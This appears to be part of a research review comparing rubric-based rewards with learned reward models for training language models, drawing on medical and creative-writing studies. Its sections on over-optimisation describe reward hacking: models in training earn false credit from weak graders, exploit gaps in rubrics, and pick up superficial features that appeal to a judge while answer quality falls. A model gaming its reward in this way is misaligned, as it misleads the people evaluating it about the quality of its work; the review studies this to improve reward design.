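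Rubrics are often poor at ranking high-quality answers, which is the comparison that matters in training. Zhang and colleagues compared rubric scores with the preferences of GPT-4.1, which they treated as the true judge. When both answers came from a weaker model, initial rubrics picked the preferred one 66% of the time. When both came from a stronger model, this fell to 40%, with ties counted as errors. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people's rubric scores put excellent and good outputs in the right order 53% of the time, compared with 60% for good and intermediate ones.

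To improve the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two high-scoring answers and add criteria that distinguished them. In one case, two answers about a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes tied at 18 points out of 20. Only one mentioned an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, so GPT-4.1 added the scan as a criterion. After four such revisions using varied strong answers, accuracy on the stronger pairs rose from 40% to 48%.

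### What graders and rubrics miss

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward while the quality of the answers falls. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A grader may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To measure the first, they took criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as satisfied by a model in training, and had three stronger models check them. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three rejected 39% of the new credits early in medical training and 65% later on. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the grader for both training and testing in their main experiments, so some of their gain on HealthBench may have come from the grader's mistakes.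 This objection applies less to their multiple-choice gain.

The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. This accounted for about a third of the false credits. Writing a configural rule into a rubric is therefore not enough if the grader gives credit for meeting only half of it.

The second cause remained even with the better grader. When three frontier models compared answers using the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to checking that it was correct or avoided something undesirable.

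Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these omissions caused the decline, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. Both explanations seem to be partly right. Regrouping the same criteria helped, so the sum matters. But when the researchers put all the criteria in one group, so that none could make up for another, appropriateness was still only 36.9, far below the original model's 54.1. Much of the loss must have had another cause, plausibly the missing criteria.

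Some remedies add criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores answers on a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This may make it harder for a model to cater to a grader's quirks, but the average reward remains a weighted sum, so meeting easy criteria can still make up for missing a critical one.

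### Learned reward models compared with rubrics

A reward model trained on preferences can pick up standards that nobody wrote down, such as the twists and new ideas that Spangher and colleagues' criteria missed. It can also learn features that happened to accompany the preferred answers. In a 2023 experiment that *RubricArmor* (2026) cites, Leo Gao and colleagues trained against a learned reward model and scored the results with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences. Beyond a certain point, further training lowered the gold score.

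*Writing-Zero* (2025) found a similar result in creative writing. A language model trained with a conventional reward model scored unusually high on a public writing benchmark but poorly on the researchers' own test. Training with a reward model that compared two pieces of writing led to better scores on that test.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. In medical experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the same language model on each kind of reward and compared its answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Their results support the claim only for good rubrics.

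| Reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubrics revised with four varied pairs of strong answers | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| Reward model trained on the original model's answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Reward model trained on a stronger model's answers | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 30.3% |

The initial rubrics did no better than a learned reward model, while the revised ones did better than all three. In longer training, performance with the initial rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly. The revised rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

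Adding a stronger model's answers to the reward model's training data raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that appealed to the judge. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which favours rubrics in one respect, but it also supplied the preferences for the reward models. Learned reward models might have done better with far more than the 5,000 to 10,000 pairs used here.

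Rubrics are easier to correct than learned reward models because a developer can see which criteria an answer met. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a preference between two answers does not show this. A developer reading the medical rubrics can notice that they barely cover burying urgent advice in a long answer. To find the same gap in a learned reward model, the developer would have to test it on answers that bury urgent advice.

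### Writers and physicians as the judges

Professional writers can show what they value by editing, without explaining it. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) used their edits to train a reward model for writing quality. On new pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing, the model's preferences matched experts' 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than a point. On a benchmark of writing preferences, existing reward models and leading language models did little better than chance.

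The researchers used the reward model to choose among several edited versions of a paragraph, which puts much less optimization pressure on it than thousands of rounds of training would. Because the reward model had learned from short passages, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) applied it only to passages of 150 to 400 words. Anyone who used it to train a model to write whole stories would be relying on its scores for texts unlike those it had learned from.

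Written rubrics for fiction have a different weakness. Experts often disagree about whether a story meets a criterion. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports kappas of .39 for structure and pacing and .27 for coherence among experts who applied pass-or-fail tests to 48 stories. A grader can't reliably match expert verdicts that vary this much.

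Physicians agree somewhat more. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians compared pairs of answers to 7,034 medical questions. They were unanimous on 55% and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average (kappa = .47). They agreed with one another more than with the users who had compared the same answers earlier. A reward model trained on users' choices could therefore predict those choices well and still steer a medical model away from the answers physicians prefer.

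Rubrics written by physicians had no clear advantage as training targets. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and scored them on 1,000 others against physicians' criteria. Models trained on the physicians' own rubrics scored 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that a language model wrote using reference answers and 32.0% for rubrics it wrote without them. Models trained with a grader that had no rubric scored 23.9%. Physicians' knowledge seems to have helped even when it came through a reference answer instead of a list of criteria.

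That test still scored answers criterion by criterion. *CLR-voyance* (2026) compared a rubric-based grader with the overall verdicts of four physicians, who did not know which model had written each answer. Kappa was .42, close to the .47 among ClinAlign's physicians. But the two studies used different cases and physicians, so the similarity doesn't show that the grader could substitute for another physician. The grader's agreement with physicians here is also weak evidence of how well it would agree with them on answers from a model trained against it, since that model may have learned to exploit cases where they disagree.
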